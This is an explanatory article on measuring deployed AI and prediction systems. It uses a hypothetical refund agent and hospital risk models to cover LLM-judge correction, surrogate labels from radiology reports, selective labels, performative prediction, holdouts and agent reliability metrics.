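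Drift in the judge can also hide a real rise in the agent's errors. Suppose the agent's error rate rises to 6% while the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.55. The judge flags 330 of the 600 errors and 470 of the 9,400 right decisions, for the same total of 800 as before. The flagged rate is still 8% and the corrected rate is still 4%, although the agent now makes 200 more mistakes a day.

A small random sample, labelled by staff who can't see the judge's verdicts, guards against both problems. In a weekly sample of 1,000 requests, staff would still find about 40 errors in the first case, but the judge would have raised about 77 false alarms instead of 48. In the second case, staff would find about 60 errors instead of 40, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

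Forty errors are too few to measure sensitivity well, so the retailer should also keep a set of known errors and rerun the judge on it whenever the model or prompt changes. The retailer still needs the weekly sample, because old cases can't show how well the judge handles new kinds of request.

The same labels can correct the error rate directly. Prediction-powered inference is a general method for combining many machine predictions with a small set of human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* considers a refined version, PPI++, which for an error rate amounts to

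estimate = error rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged rate in all traffic − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

The weight λ sets how much the judge's flags adjust the estimate, and at zero they have no effect. Suppose staff label 1,000 random requests from one week and find 46 errors, or 4.6%. The judge flagged 9.5% of the same requests but only 8.0% of all traffic, so the sample probably contains more than its share of errors. With λ = 0.4, the estimate becomes 4.6% + 0.4 × (8.0% − 9.5%) = 4.0%.

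At the refund judge's accuracy, λ = 0.4 is about the best weight. It narrows the margin of error from 1.2 points without the judge to 1.0. This is a useful but modest gain, roughly as if staff had labelled 1,400 requests instead of 1,000. With λ = 1, the margin would widen to about 1.5 points, because the judge's many false alarms would add more noise than its verdicts remove. The method isn't limited to yes-or-no verdicts, so the retailer could also use it to estimate the average overpayment per request.

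When the retailer releases a new agent, PPI++ needs labels from that agent. The other correction could reuse the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the old agent, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that this works only if the judge behaves the same way on both agents. That assumption is risky if the new agent's mistakes are more plausible.

### How closely judges match experts on agent traces

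An agent's trace is the record of its steps, and several recent papers compare how models and people grade such traces. Many report raw agreement, which is misleading when errors are rare. The refund judge gives the right verdict on 94.4% of requests, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right on 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

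A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The refund judge scores 0.51, and the judge that never flags scores 0.

Two checks can have high raw agreement even when they agree little more often than chance would predict. *AgentLTL* (2026) used a rule-based check and a model judge to decide whether agents' answers were grounded in what their tools had returned. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. The rule-based check accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Both were software, so the comparison doesn't show which one an expert would side with.

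Judges have done considerably better when compared with human graders. For *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three annotators graded 117 traces on six dimensions. On the development set, kappa between judge and humans ranged from 0.64 to 0.86 across the dimensions. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.77 overall on the development set and 0.74 on the test set. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a higher kappa, 0.84 to 0.92, for whether agents had met individual subgoals. Its judge had grading notes, and the study counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises the figure.

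Judges and humans seem to agree less about how an agent worked than about what it produced. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests agents that try to explain the inner workings of neural networks. Kappa between judges and humans was 0.75 for the agents' descriptions and 0.86 for task accuracy, but 0.48 for the soundness of the agents' plans to validate an explanation. The human annotators also agreed less with each other about the plans, so the judges aren't the only cause of the lower kappa.

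*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests how well models plan experiments, likewise compares judge-expert agreement with agreement among experts. The rank correlations were 0.59 and 0.72 between experts and judges, and 0.65 between experts. By this measure, judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, though 30 traces from ten models are limited evidence.

Fluent writing may make judging harder. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), a judge and human annotators assessed explanations of agents' actions. They agreed 94–97% of the time when the explanations came from the paper's own method, but at most 70% when they all came from a language model. The paper suggests that people and judges may weigh fluency, apparent completeness and evidence from the trace differently.

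*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had three experts label 100 agent runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and gave them the same information the judge had. This is a fair test of a judge's reasoning, but it can't reveal mistakes caused by missing information. An expert and a judge who both see only the kettle's dispatch date will agree that the denial was right. The retailer also can't use kappa in the correction formula, which needs sensitivity and specificity measured on the retailer's own requests.

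### Labels taken from radiology reports

Hospitals have a substitute signal that costs them little extra. When an AI tool marks a scan as showing a suspected brain haemorrhage, a radiologist usually reads the scan anyway and writes a report. Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology (ACR), uses these reports to monitor imaging tools. Nirujan and colleagues describe it as a closed loop, and ACR (2026) summarises the technical account that its staff published in the college's journal. The process has five steps:

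1. The hospital submits the AI tool's result, details of the scan, patient demographics and the report, with identifying details removed.
2. A language model reads the report and answers a fixed question. For haemorrhages, ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* give a sample prompt that asks whether the radiologist reports one and allows only "positive" or "negative".
3. The registry compares this answer with the AI tool's result and calculates how often they match.
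4. The hospital compares its own match rate with the national rate, which the *Assess AI Report User Guide* shows with a 95% confidence interval.
5. Local staff investigate the disagreements and feed what they confirm back into the monitoring.

ACR calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has annotated the case for this purpose. The registry covers conditions from brain haemorrhage to neck fractures. Early on, four health systems were fully live and dozens more were joining, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*.

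The language model can misread a report, which changes how good the imaging tool appears to be. Flanders and colleagues tested the approach outside the registry, on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals that a commercial haemorrhage detector had processed. Nine language models read the reports, and the researchers measured the detector against different combinations of their answers. The detector's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.522 when GPT-4o alone supplied the labels and 0.571 when all nine models voted. The detector's output was the same in both cases, so a hospital that changed its label-reading model could mistake the difference for an improvement in the detector.

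Radiologists on the team read 1,726 reports and judged 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. For instance, a report containing only "no change" doesn't show whether there was bleeding before. The prompt also caused errors, and the models often classified scalp swelling as bleeding inside the skull.

The choice of sample also affects how accurate the label reader appears. The best model in the study had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of only 0.72, but the team had mostly reviewed reports on which the detector and the language models disagreed. With these values, the correction formula gives a negative haemorrhage rate for any flagged rate below 28%, and Flanders and colleagues reported haemorrhages in 4.7% of their scans. *Real World Performance Evaluation* (2025) tuned GPT-4o's prompt on 400 reports and tested it on 100 others labelled by senior radiologists, where kappa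 was 0.92, then used it to label the rest of the 52,719 reports. The different samples probably explain part of the gap between the two studies' results.

A third study, described in AuntMinnie's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, examined a haemorrhage detector that flagged 13,569 of 332,809 scans. Researchers reviewed 200 of the flagged scans. ChatGPT-4 Turbo correctly classed 120 as positive and 79 as negative, so about two in five of the reviewed alarms were false. Because the study sampled only flagged scans, it couldn't measure how many haemorrhages the detector missed.

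Even a perfectly read report can be wrong. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* compared a detector with routine reports on 4,946 scans. The two disagreed on 162 scans, and a neuroradiologist confirmed haemorrhages in 62 of these. Both had found another 205, which brought the total to 267 known haemorrhages. The reports had missed 29 of them (10.9%) and the detector 33 (12.4%). Using the reports as labels would have counted the 29 haemorrhages that only the detector found as false alarms.

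Local reviewers can resolve such cases because they can look at the scan itself. But if they review only the scans on which the detector and the radiologist disagreed, they will never see a haemorrhage that both missed. To find any of those, a hospital would also have to have them review a random sample of scans on which the two agreed.

The radiologists may not have been independent of the detector either. In the hospitals that Flanders and colleagues studied, radiologists could see the detector's result while dictating their reports. If that result leads a radiologist to report a haemorrhage that isn't there, the report agrees with the detector's mistake and the case never reaches a reviewer.

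## Measuring outcomes that the decision itself changed or hid

When a radiologist follows a detector's suggestion, the detector influences the label it is checked against. Decisions can also hide or change the outcome. If a retailer denies a refund for a kettle, the kettle never comes back, so nobody learns whether the claim was honest. If a hospital's model warns of an illness, doctors may prevent it, and the warning then looks mistaken. Waiting helps when outcomes arrive late, but not when the decision has hidden or changed them.

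### When the decision hides the outcome

Denied refunds are an example of selective labels, where the operator sees outcomes only for cases decided one way. Complaints supply only some of the missing outcomes.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem at a company that made small loans. When an AI system would have rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had accepted, the company could check whether that person had repaid. It had no repayment to check when the system would have accepted someone the officer had rejected, because no loan was made. Bail decisions have the same gap, since detention hides whether a defendant would have returned to court or committed another crime, which bail risk tools are meant to predict (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

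Findings from approved cases may not hold for denied ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail when approved cases are used to learn about denied ones, even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. This can happen with the refund agent, which denies every request that it counts as more than 30 days old, so the retailer has no approved requests of that kind to learn from.

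Outcomes are even harder to estimate when decisions depend on unrecorded information. For example, an employee may approve a claim because the customer sounded convincing on the phone, which no record shows. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only by assuming that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case has some chance of revealing its outcome. When decision-makers act on unrecorded information, the paper can give only a range of possible values.

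### When the decision changes the outcome

Suppose a model correctly estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of an illness without treatment. Doctors treat all of them, which halves the risk, and 20 fall ill. Judged by these outcomes, the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, even though its estimate was correct.

If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will predict a 20% risk for such patients. Doctors who treat only patients above 30% will then stop treating them, and 40 of the next 100 will fall ill. Retraining again will restore the warning. The hospital would swing between 20 and 40 cases per 100 patients, because each model is trained on outcomes that the previous one affected.

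A prediction can change what it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that retraining on the changed data soon recreates the problem.

When Scotland's health service updated SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission over the next 12 months, it had to account for the old score's possible effect on the training data. Family doctors could already see version 3 scores when the records used to train version 4 were created. If version 3 flagged a risk factor and doctors responded with extra care, that factor could look harmless in the new data. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, warn that simply replacing version 3 could then take care away from people who need it. They propose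 showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which slightly reduces accuracy. This guards against underestimating risk but doesn't measure how much the old score changed admissions.

### Why a harmful model can score well

A prediction can also come true because people act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital reserves the treatment for those who a model predicts will live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

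Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 patients with slow tumours and 40 of 100 with fast tumours survive for six months with radiotherapy. Without it, 60 patients with slow tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast tumours do. The new policy therefore cuts the number of survivors from 100 to 80, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because the hospital has made the outcome worse for the patients it expected to die.

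A helpful model can also look worse after deployment. If it prompts doctors to treat high-risk patients who previously went untreated, and the treatment works, those patients' outcomes move closer to those of low-risk patients and AUC can fall. A hospital that watched only AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed no treatments or the changes had no effect. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 treated patients would still have to fall ill for the model to stay calibrated. The proof covers only a simple setting, with two kinds of patient and doctors who previously treated everyone or no one, but it is enough to show that good scores can't establish that a model helps.

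van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. The hospital gives the model to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others, then compares how the patients of the two groups fare.

### Where repeated retraining leads

The swings between 20 and 40 cases are one possible result of retraining. In other cases, the model and its data settle down. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses a video platform as an example. People watch a video partly for its quality and partly because the platform promotes videos that it expects them to watch. Suppose quality alone accounts for 4 minutes of viewing, and every predicted minute adds another half a minute through promotion. Then

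actual minutes = 4 + 0.5 × predicted minutes

A model that starts by predicting 0 minutes will predict 4 after one round of retraining, then 6, 7 and 7.5, approaching 8, where prediction and outcome agree. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) defines such a model as performatively stable, meaning that if the platform deploys it, retraining on the resulting data produces the same model. Its predictions are accurate, but half of the 8 minutes come from the platform's promotion.

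If s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model and β is the strength of the model's influence, retraining settles at s / (1 − β) when β lies between −1 and 1. With β = 1.2, the predictions would grow without limit. Hardt shows that a large enough penalty on big predictions prevents this. If δ is the size of the penalty, then

next prediction = (s + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

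With δ = 2.4, the predictions settle at about 1.8 minutes, which is far too low as a forecast of viewing time. But if β is the same for every video, the model still ranks the videos by quality.

The operator can also estimate its influence from three successive models. If they predict 4, 6 and 7 minutes, the second change is half the first, so β is 0.5 and s is 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. This method requires quality and viewers' responses to stay the same throughout, and Hardt's proof assumes unlimited data.

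A treatment threshold is harder to analyse, because a tiny change in a score can switch treatment on or off. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), almost all earlier research assumed that predictions influence outcomes only weakly and smoothly. Newer results don't depend on that assumption, but a stable model isn't necessarily useful, because it may have settled on a harmful policy.

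### Monitoring only untreated patients

A hospital might check its model only on untreated patients, since treatment didn't alter their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines when this works.

Measuring a model's error rate only on untreated patients can mislead because doctors' habits change which patients remain in the sample. Suppose a model correctly gives 900 patients a 10% risk and flags another 100 with a 40% risk. A prediction counts as wrong if a flagged patient stays well or an unflagged one falls ill. At first, doctors treat only 10 of the flagged patients. Among the 990 untreated patients, the model makes about 144 errors, or 14.5%. Once doctors trust the model, they treat 90 of the flagged patients, and the error rate among the remaining 910 falls to 10.5%. The model hasn't changed, but its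 error rate falls because the sample has fewer flagged patients, whose outcomes are harder to predict.

Feng and colleagues therefore compare patients with the same predicted risk. Among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40%, about 40% fall ill in both periods. This comparison gives valid results if either of two assumptions holds:

- Conditional exchangeability: among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' choice of whom to treat has nothing to do with who would have fallen ill without treatment. The comparison can also take other recorded facts into account.
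- Time-constant selection bias: doctors may use unrecorded information, but its effect stays the same over time. For example, if they always spot some of the sickest patients, perhaps only 35% of the untreated patients at "40%" fall ill. If the true risk rises by 10 points, the untreated rate rises from 35% to 45%, and the change is still visible.

The hospital must also use separate data for retraining and monitoring. Otherwise, an outcome used to check the model also shapes its next version.

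In simulations, the method kept false alarms near the intended 10% once it had enough initial data. When doctors trusted the model heavily, detection was substantially delayed for changes that mainly affected high-risk patients, because doctors were treating almost all of those patients. When unrecorded influences on treatment changed at the same moment as the patients' risk, the chance of detecting the change dropped by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider that timing unlikely, since doctors would have to know exactly when the model began to fail.

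They then replayed the records of 2,434 surgical patients to monitor a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They trained it on data from January 2018 to May 2019, left it unchanged, and began monitoring in December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested the change had begun in May. The hospital had altered how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed who had surgery and how healthy they were, so the cause wasn't clear from the alarm alone.

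A second version of the model, retrained after every 10 observations, triggered no alarm. Its AUC was 0.59 early in the pandemic and later rose to 0.63. The comparison favors retraining but is uneven, because monitoring of the retrained version began only in October 2020, after a baseline period that already included several months of the suspected change. Both tests assumed conditional exchangeability, which can't be confirmed from the records.

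### Choosing what to monitor

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines which measure a hospital should monitor. Its example is a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Doctors who see a high risk can book a follow-up appointment, which may prevent the readmission. The study compares three measures, each with ordinary hospital data and with data from patients randomly assigned to follow-up or no follow-up.

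| What the monitor checks | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model's predictions come true on average | Easy to understand | The average can hide a decline in one group |
| The same measure within chosen groups | Can detect a problem confined to one group | Needs more data, and the affected patients may not match any chosen group |
| Whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group | Sensitive, and needs no weighting | Hard to interpret, as the fault may have existed from the start |

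The first two measures need each patient weighted by the inverse of the probability of the action taken. If a high-risk patient had a 1 in 10 chance of going without follow-up and did go without it, that patient counts as ten. The weighted sample then represents everyone, including similar patients who received follow-up. The probabilities are known if follow-up was assigned at random. Otherwise the hospital has to estimate them, and the study proposes a period after launch just for learning how doctors respond to the model.

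Weighting also works only if every patient has some chance of receiving each action. If doctors almost always follow the model, the few patients they treat differently receive very large weights. If doctors always follow it, weighting is impossible because no patients received the other action. This problem becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate.

The simulations covered 12 kinds of sudden decline. A monitor that ignored the effect of follow-up was the fastest to raise an alarm when the decline affected everyone, partly because the launch alone had already lowered its figures, but it was among the slowest in other cases. Of the methods that allowed for follow-up, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the decline.

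Randomised data sped up detection when the decline was among patients who received follow-up, but slowed it when the decline was among those who didn't, because ordinary care already supplied more data on patients without follow-up. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for extreme predictions in ordinary data is a reasonable choice for this model. This approach depends on doctors having no important unrecorded reasons for their choices, so a hospital that doubts this has a stronger case for randomising.

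### Approving some denials at random

The safest way to learn about the refund agent's denials is to reverse a few at random. Each day, the retailer approves a random 40 (2%) of the 2,000 requests the agent would deny. It pays the refunds, takes the goods back and has the warehouse inspect them. Staff shouldn't know which returns are random exceptions, because that could affect their verdict.

Suppose 4 of the 40 claims turn out to be honest. The retailer would then estimate that 10% of denials are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 23%. After 30 days, it has 1,200 cases. If 120 are honest, the estimate is still 10%, but the interval narrows to about 2 percentage points either way.

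Each sampled case stands for 50 denials, because each had a 1 in 50 chance of selection. The 4 honest claims therefore represent about 200 wrongful denials a day, or half of the agent's 400 daily errors. The general formula is

estimated wrongful denials = sum of (1 / probability of approval) over the honest claims in the sample

The probabilities can differ between claims. To save money, the retailer could approve 1% of 500 expensive claims and 4% of 1,500 cheap ones. That would give it 5 expensive cases that each stand for 100, and 60 cheap ones that each stand for 25. One honest claim among the expensive cases would raise the estimate by 100, so saving money this way makes the estimate less precise. If the retailer never makes exceptions for some kind of claim, it learns nothing about that kind.

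The decision record has to include the probability and mark the approval as random. Otherwise, an analyst may mistake it for the agent's own decision. The draw should be fixed for each order so that a customer can't keep resubmitting a claim until it is approved at random.

At $40 a refund, the 36 dishonest claims cost $1,440 a day, or about $43,000 over 30 days. The retailer can stop sampling when the estimate is precise enough, or keep a smaller sample running to catch later changes. It can also use the sample to retrain the model on honest claims that the agent would have denied.

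### Holdouts and outside audits

A holdout is a randomly chosen group whose care or treatment the model does not influence. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes treating some patients without using the risk score, so that the hospital can train the next version of the model on their outcomes. Doctors can still treat these patients using their own judgement. In the earlier example, if nobody treated the held-out patients, about 40% would fall ill, and the retrained model would still give its warning.

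A small holdout gives the next model too little data, while a large one leaves many people without the score's benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that a well-chosen size can limit the growth of total costs to N^(2/3) for a population of N. A health service eight times as large would then have about four times the total cost, or half as much per person.

Before launch, a hospital can record a model's predictions for every patient without showing them to clinicians. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial in which a children's hospital did this for 1,052 admissions. The hidden predictions couldn't alter care, but such a trial can't show how clinicians will respond once they see them.

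An outside audit measures outcomes through a channel that the decision doesn't control. The retailer could send prepaid labels to a random sample of denied customers and have an independent inspector examine their goods, or check their delivery dates with the carrier. Customers who don't reply would be missing from the results, and dishonest ones may be less likely to reply.

Audits work only if the fact being checked exists regardless of the operator's decision. A kettle is cracked whether or not the retailer pays for it, and the carrier has the delivery date either way. But an auditor can't find out whether a treated patient would have fallen ill without treatment, or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

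### When randomising is unfair or dangerous

Random exceptions treat similar people differently. Two customers with the same dishonest claim may receive different answers, and an honest customer may be denied because chance picked someone else. But without exceptions, all 200 customers wrongly denied each day lose out, and the retailer may never find the cause. The exceptions only add approvals, because approved goods already come back for inspection and the retailer never needs to deny an honest customer at random.

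Medical holdouts are harder to defend because patients in the holdout may go without a useful score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses informed consent, truth-telling and clinical equipoise (genuine uncertainty about which option is better for the patient). A holdout is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the score helps, and withholding the score to get cleaner data becomes very hard to defend once good evidence shows that it prevents deaths.

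Some random exceptions should never be made. A court shouldn't release defendants it considers dangerous just to see whether they reoffend, because that would put other people at risk without their consent. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that an agency running a child-maltreatment hotline learns the outcome only for reports it investigates. Investigating families at random would intrude on many who had done nothing wrong, and ignoring serious reports at random could lead to a child's death.

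An operator can sometimes randomise which acceptable system handles a case, without overriding any decision. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which people make every decision but only a random half receive AI advice. The same reasoning works for two refund agents that each handle a random 5,000 requests. Suppose Agent A approves 3,900 honest and 100 dishonest claims, while Agent B approves 3,950 honest and 150 dishonest ones. Random assignment gave both about the same number of honest claims, so B must have denied about 50 fewer of them, even though nobody inspected the denied items. B also paid 50 more dishonest claims, so the choice between the agents depends on which error matters more. A difference seen on one day could be chance, but chance would not explain the same difference every day for a month.

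This comparison shows which agent wrongly denies fewer people, but not how many people each one wrongly denies. It also needs two systems that the operator is willing to use. Courts and hotlines may already have something similar if chance decides which official handles a case. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a person whom one official rejects might have been accepted by another, but the assumptions needed for exact answers are overly strong, according to the paper. The outcomes of cases that every official would reject also stay hidden.

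De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using expert agreement to fill some gaps in outcome data. If experienced hotline staff would all screen out a certain kind of report, the agency can treat their shared judgement as a label. In simulations, *Leveraging Expert Consistency* found that combining such judgements with observed outcomes worked best except in the method's known failure case. However, experts can agree because they share a prejudice, and the model would then learn it.

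If none of these options is available, the operator can still calculate how wrong it might be. Suppose a new refund agent, tested only on old records, would approve 300 of the requests that the current agent denied in a day. If all 300 claims were honest, the new agent would make 300 fewer errors than the current one, and if none were, it would make 300 more. The range is therefore 600 errors, or 6% of the day's 10,000 requests. D'Amour shows that outcomes from two live systems can narrow such a range. If the range still includes both better and worse results, the retailer can't tell from the old records whether to switch.

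## Measuring reliability with more than one number

Even with a sound estimate of its agent's error rate, the retailer doesn't know whether the agent keeps failing on the same kind of request or fails at random. Two agents with the same error rate can differ in this respect, and the two patterns of failure need different remedies.

### Two agents that succeed 90% of the time

Suppose a steady agent always fails the same tenth of its tasks and never fails the others. An erratic agent fails any task one time in ten. A single test gives both a score of about 90%. If a tester runs every task five times, the steady agent gets all five runs right on 90% of tasks, but the erratic one does so on only

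0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59%

Researchers call this measure pass^k, where k is the number of runs. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k tries. The erratic agent scores higher on pass@k because it will almost certainly solve any given task at least once in five tries.

The operator can route the steady agent's bad cases to people. If its failures all involve late-delivered parcels, a simple rule can send those requests to staff, and the agent gets everything else right. The erratic agent's failures don't fall into such a group, so sending a tenth of its tasks to staff removes only a tenth of its errors, unless its confidence drops on the attempts that are going wrong.

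The operator can make the erratic agent more reliable by running it five times before acting and taking the majority answer. If the runs are independent, this cuts the error rate from 10% to 0.9%, but it costs five times as much. It doesn't help with the steady agent, which would give the same wrong answer each time.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) identified four recurring concerns in how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess their systems: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into twelve metrics for AI agents, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

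| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | What a low score could mean at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs succeed or fail together | The same request is refunded once and denied the next time |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action | The agent checks the carrier's data only sometimes |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take the same steps in the same order | The agent sometimes decides before it opens the photograph |
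| | Resources | How much cost, time and tool use vary | One request costs 2 cents, then 80 cents |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail | A carrier timeout leads to a denial |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change | A new date format breaks the day count |
| | Prompts | Accuracy when someone rewords the request | Customers who write informally get more wrong answers |
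| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | The agent claims 95% and is right 70% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures | The agent is equally sure of right and wrong denials |
| | Brier score | How far confidence is from the result on each task | Either of the two faults above |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule | The agent skips an identity check |
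| | Harm severity | How bad the violations are when they happen | Money goes to a stranger's account |

The robustness metrics share one formula:

robustness = accuracy under the changed conditions / normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1

If rewording requests lowered the refund agent's accuracy from 96% to 90%, its prompt robustness would be 0.94.

The metric for the order of actions counts the edits needed to turn one run's list of steps into another's, then divides that count by the length of the longer list. Suppose one run looks up the order, queries the carrier, opens the photograph and decides, while another opens the photograph before it queries the carrier. Turning one list into the other takes two edits, and each list has four steps, so the pair scores 0.5. The mix of actions scores 1 because both runs contain the same four actions.

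Resource consistency is e^(−v), where v is the ratio of standard deviation to mean, averaged across resources. If the standard deviations of cost and time are each 40% of their means, the score is 0.67.

### The consistency formula and its correction

If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, then

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The steady agent therefore scores 1 and the erratic agent (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.

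The preprint used a different formula, which Princeton's *Methodology* page still showed in March 2026:

old consistency = 1 − s² / (p(1 − p))

Here s² is the sample variance of the results, which divides by K − 1 rather than K, where K is the number of runs. For pass-or-fail results, s² therefore equals p(1 − p) times K/(K − 1). With five runs that factor is 1.25, so every task with mixed results scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to 0. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs got the same score as one that succeeded in two. The corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04.

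Four readers independently reported the mistake. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public page that the team updates, attributes it to the choice of variance. But changing the variance alone would not have fixed it, because s² would equal p(1 − p) and every mixed task would still score 0. The published formula also divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible for a pass-or-fail task, which makes intermediate scores possible.

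Even the corrected formula flatters an erratic agent when there are few runs, because some tasks come out unanimous by luck. Over five runs, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64. The upward bias is (1 − true score) / K, so an operator can remove it with

true score = (K × observed score − 1) / (K − 1)

For 0.71 and five runs, this gives back 0.64. Without the adjustment, a fair comparison needs the same number of runs for each agent.

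An agent can also get a high consistency score by repeatedly failing the same tasks. On the tracker, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the others.

### Knowing which answers to doubt

Calibration and discrimination measure different things, and an agent can be perfect at one while useless at the other. To measure calibration, the tester groups tasks by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

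calibration = 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate

The average gives larger groups more weight. Discrimination is AUC again, here the chance that a random success has higher confidence than a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score compares each task's confidence with its result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

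Suppose two versions of the refund agent each make 400 errors on the day's 10,000 requests. The first assigns 96% confidence to every decision. The second assigns 99% confidence to 9,000 decisions, of which 90 are wrong, and 69% to the other 1,000, of which 310 are wrong.

| | Always says 96% | Says 99% or 69% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Brier score | 0.962 | 0.970 |
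| Errors among the 1,000 least confident decisions | About 40, as all are tied | 310 |

Staff who checked 1,000 decisions a day would find almost eight times as many errors with the second version. The Brier score hardly changes because, with so few errors, it mostly reflects how often the agent is right. An operator who wants to use confidence to choose cases for review should look at discrimination or count the errors among the least confident decisions.

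The kettle denial would probably have been one of the 90 errors made at 99%, because the agent's own day count gave it no reason for doubt.

### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, up from 14 in the preprint. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA might require an agent to browse the web, read a file and do a calculation. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds, and grades an agent by whether the database ends up in the right state. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

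Each agent attempted every task five times. Where providers allowed it, the team set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness in the model's choice of words. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. In separate tests, the team reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail, and changed data formats. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the traces and graded any violations.

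**Consistency.** *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the preprint, gave outcome consistency as 30% to 75%, using an old formula that scored every task with mixed results across runs as 0. The tracker now shows 0.55 to 0.87, partly because the formula changed and partly because of new models and repairs to the GAIA tests. With five runs, a mixed task can score only 0.36 or 0.04, so an agent at 0.87 still had mixed results on 14% to 20% of tasks, and an agent at 0.55 had them on 47% to 70%.

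The agents were more consistent in which actions they chose (the tracker's scores run from 0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they took them (0.58 to 0.78). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

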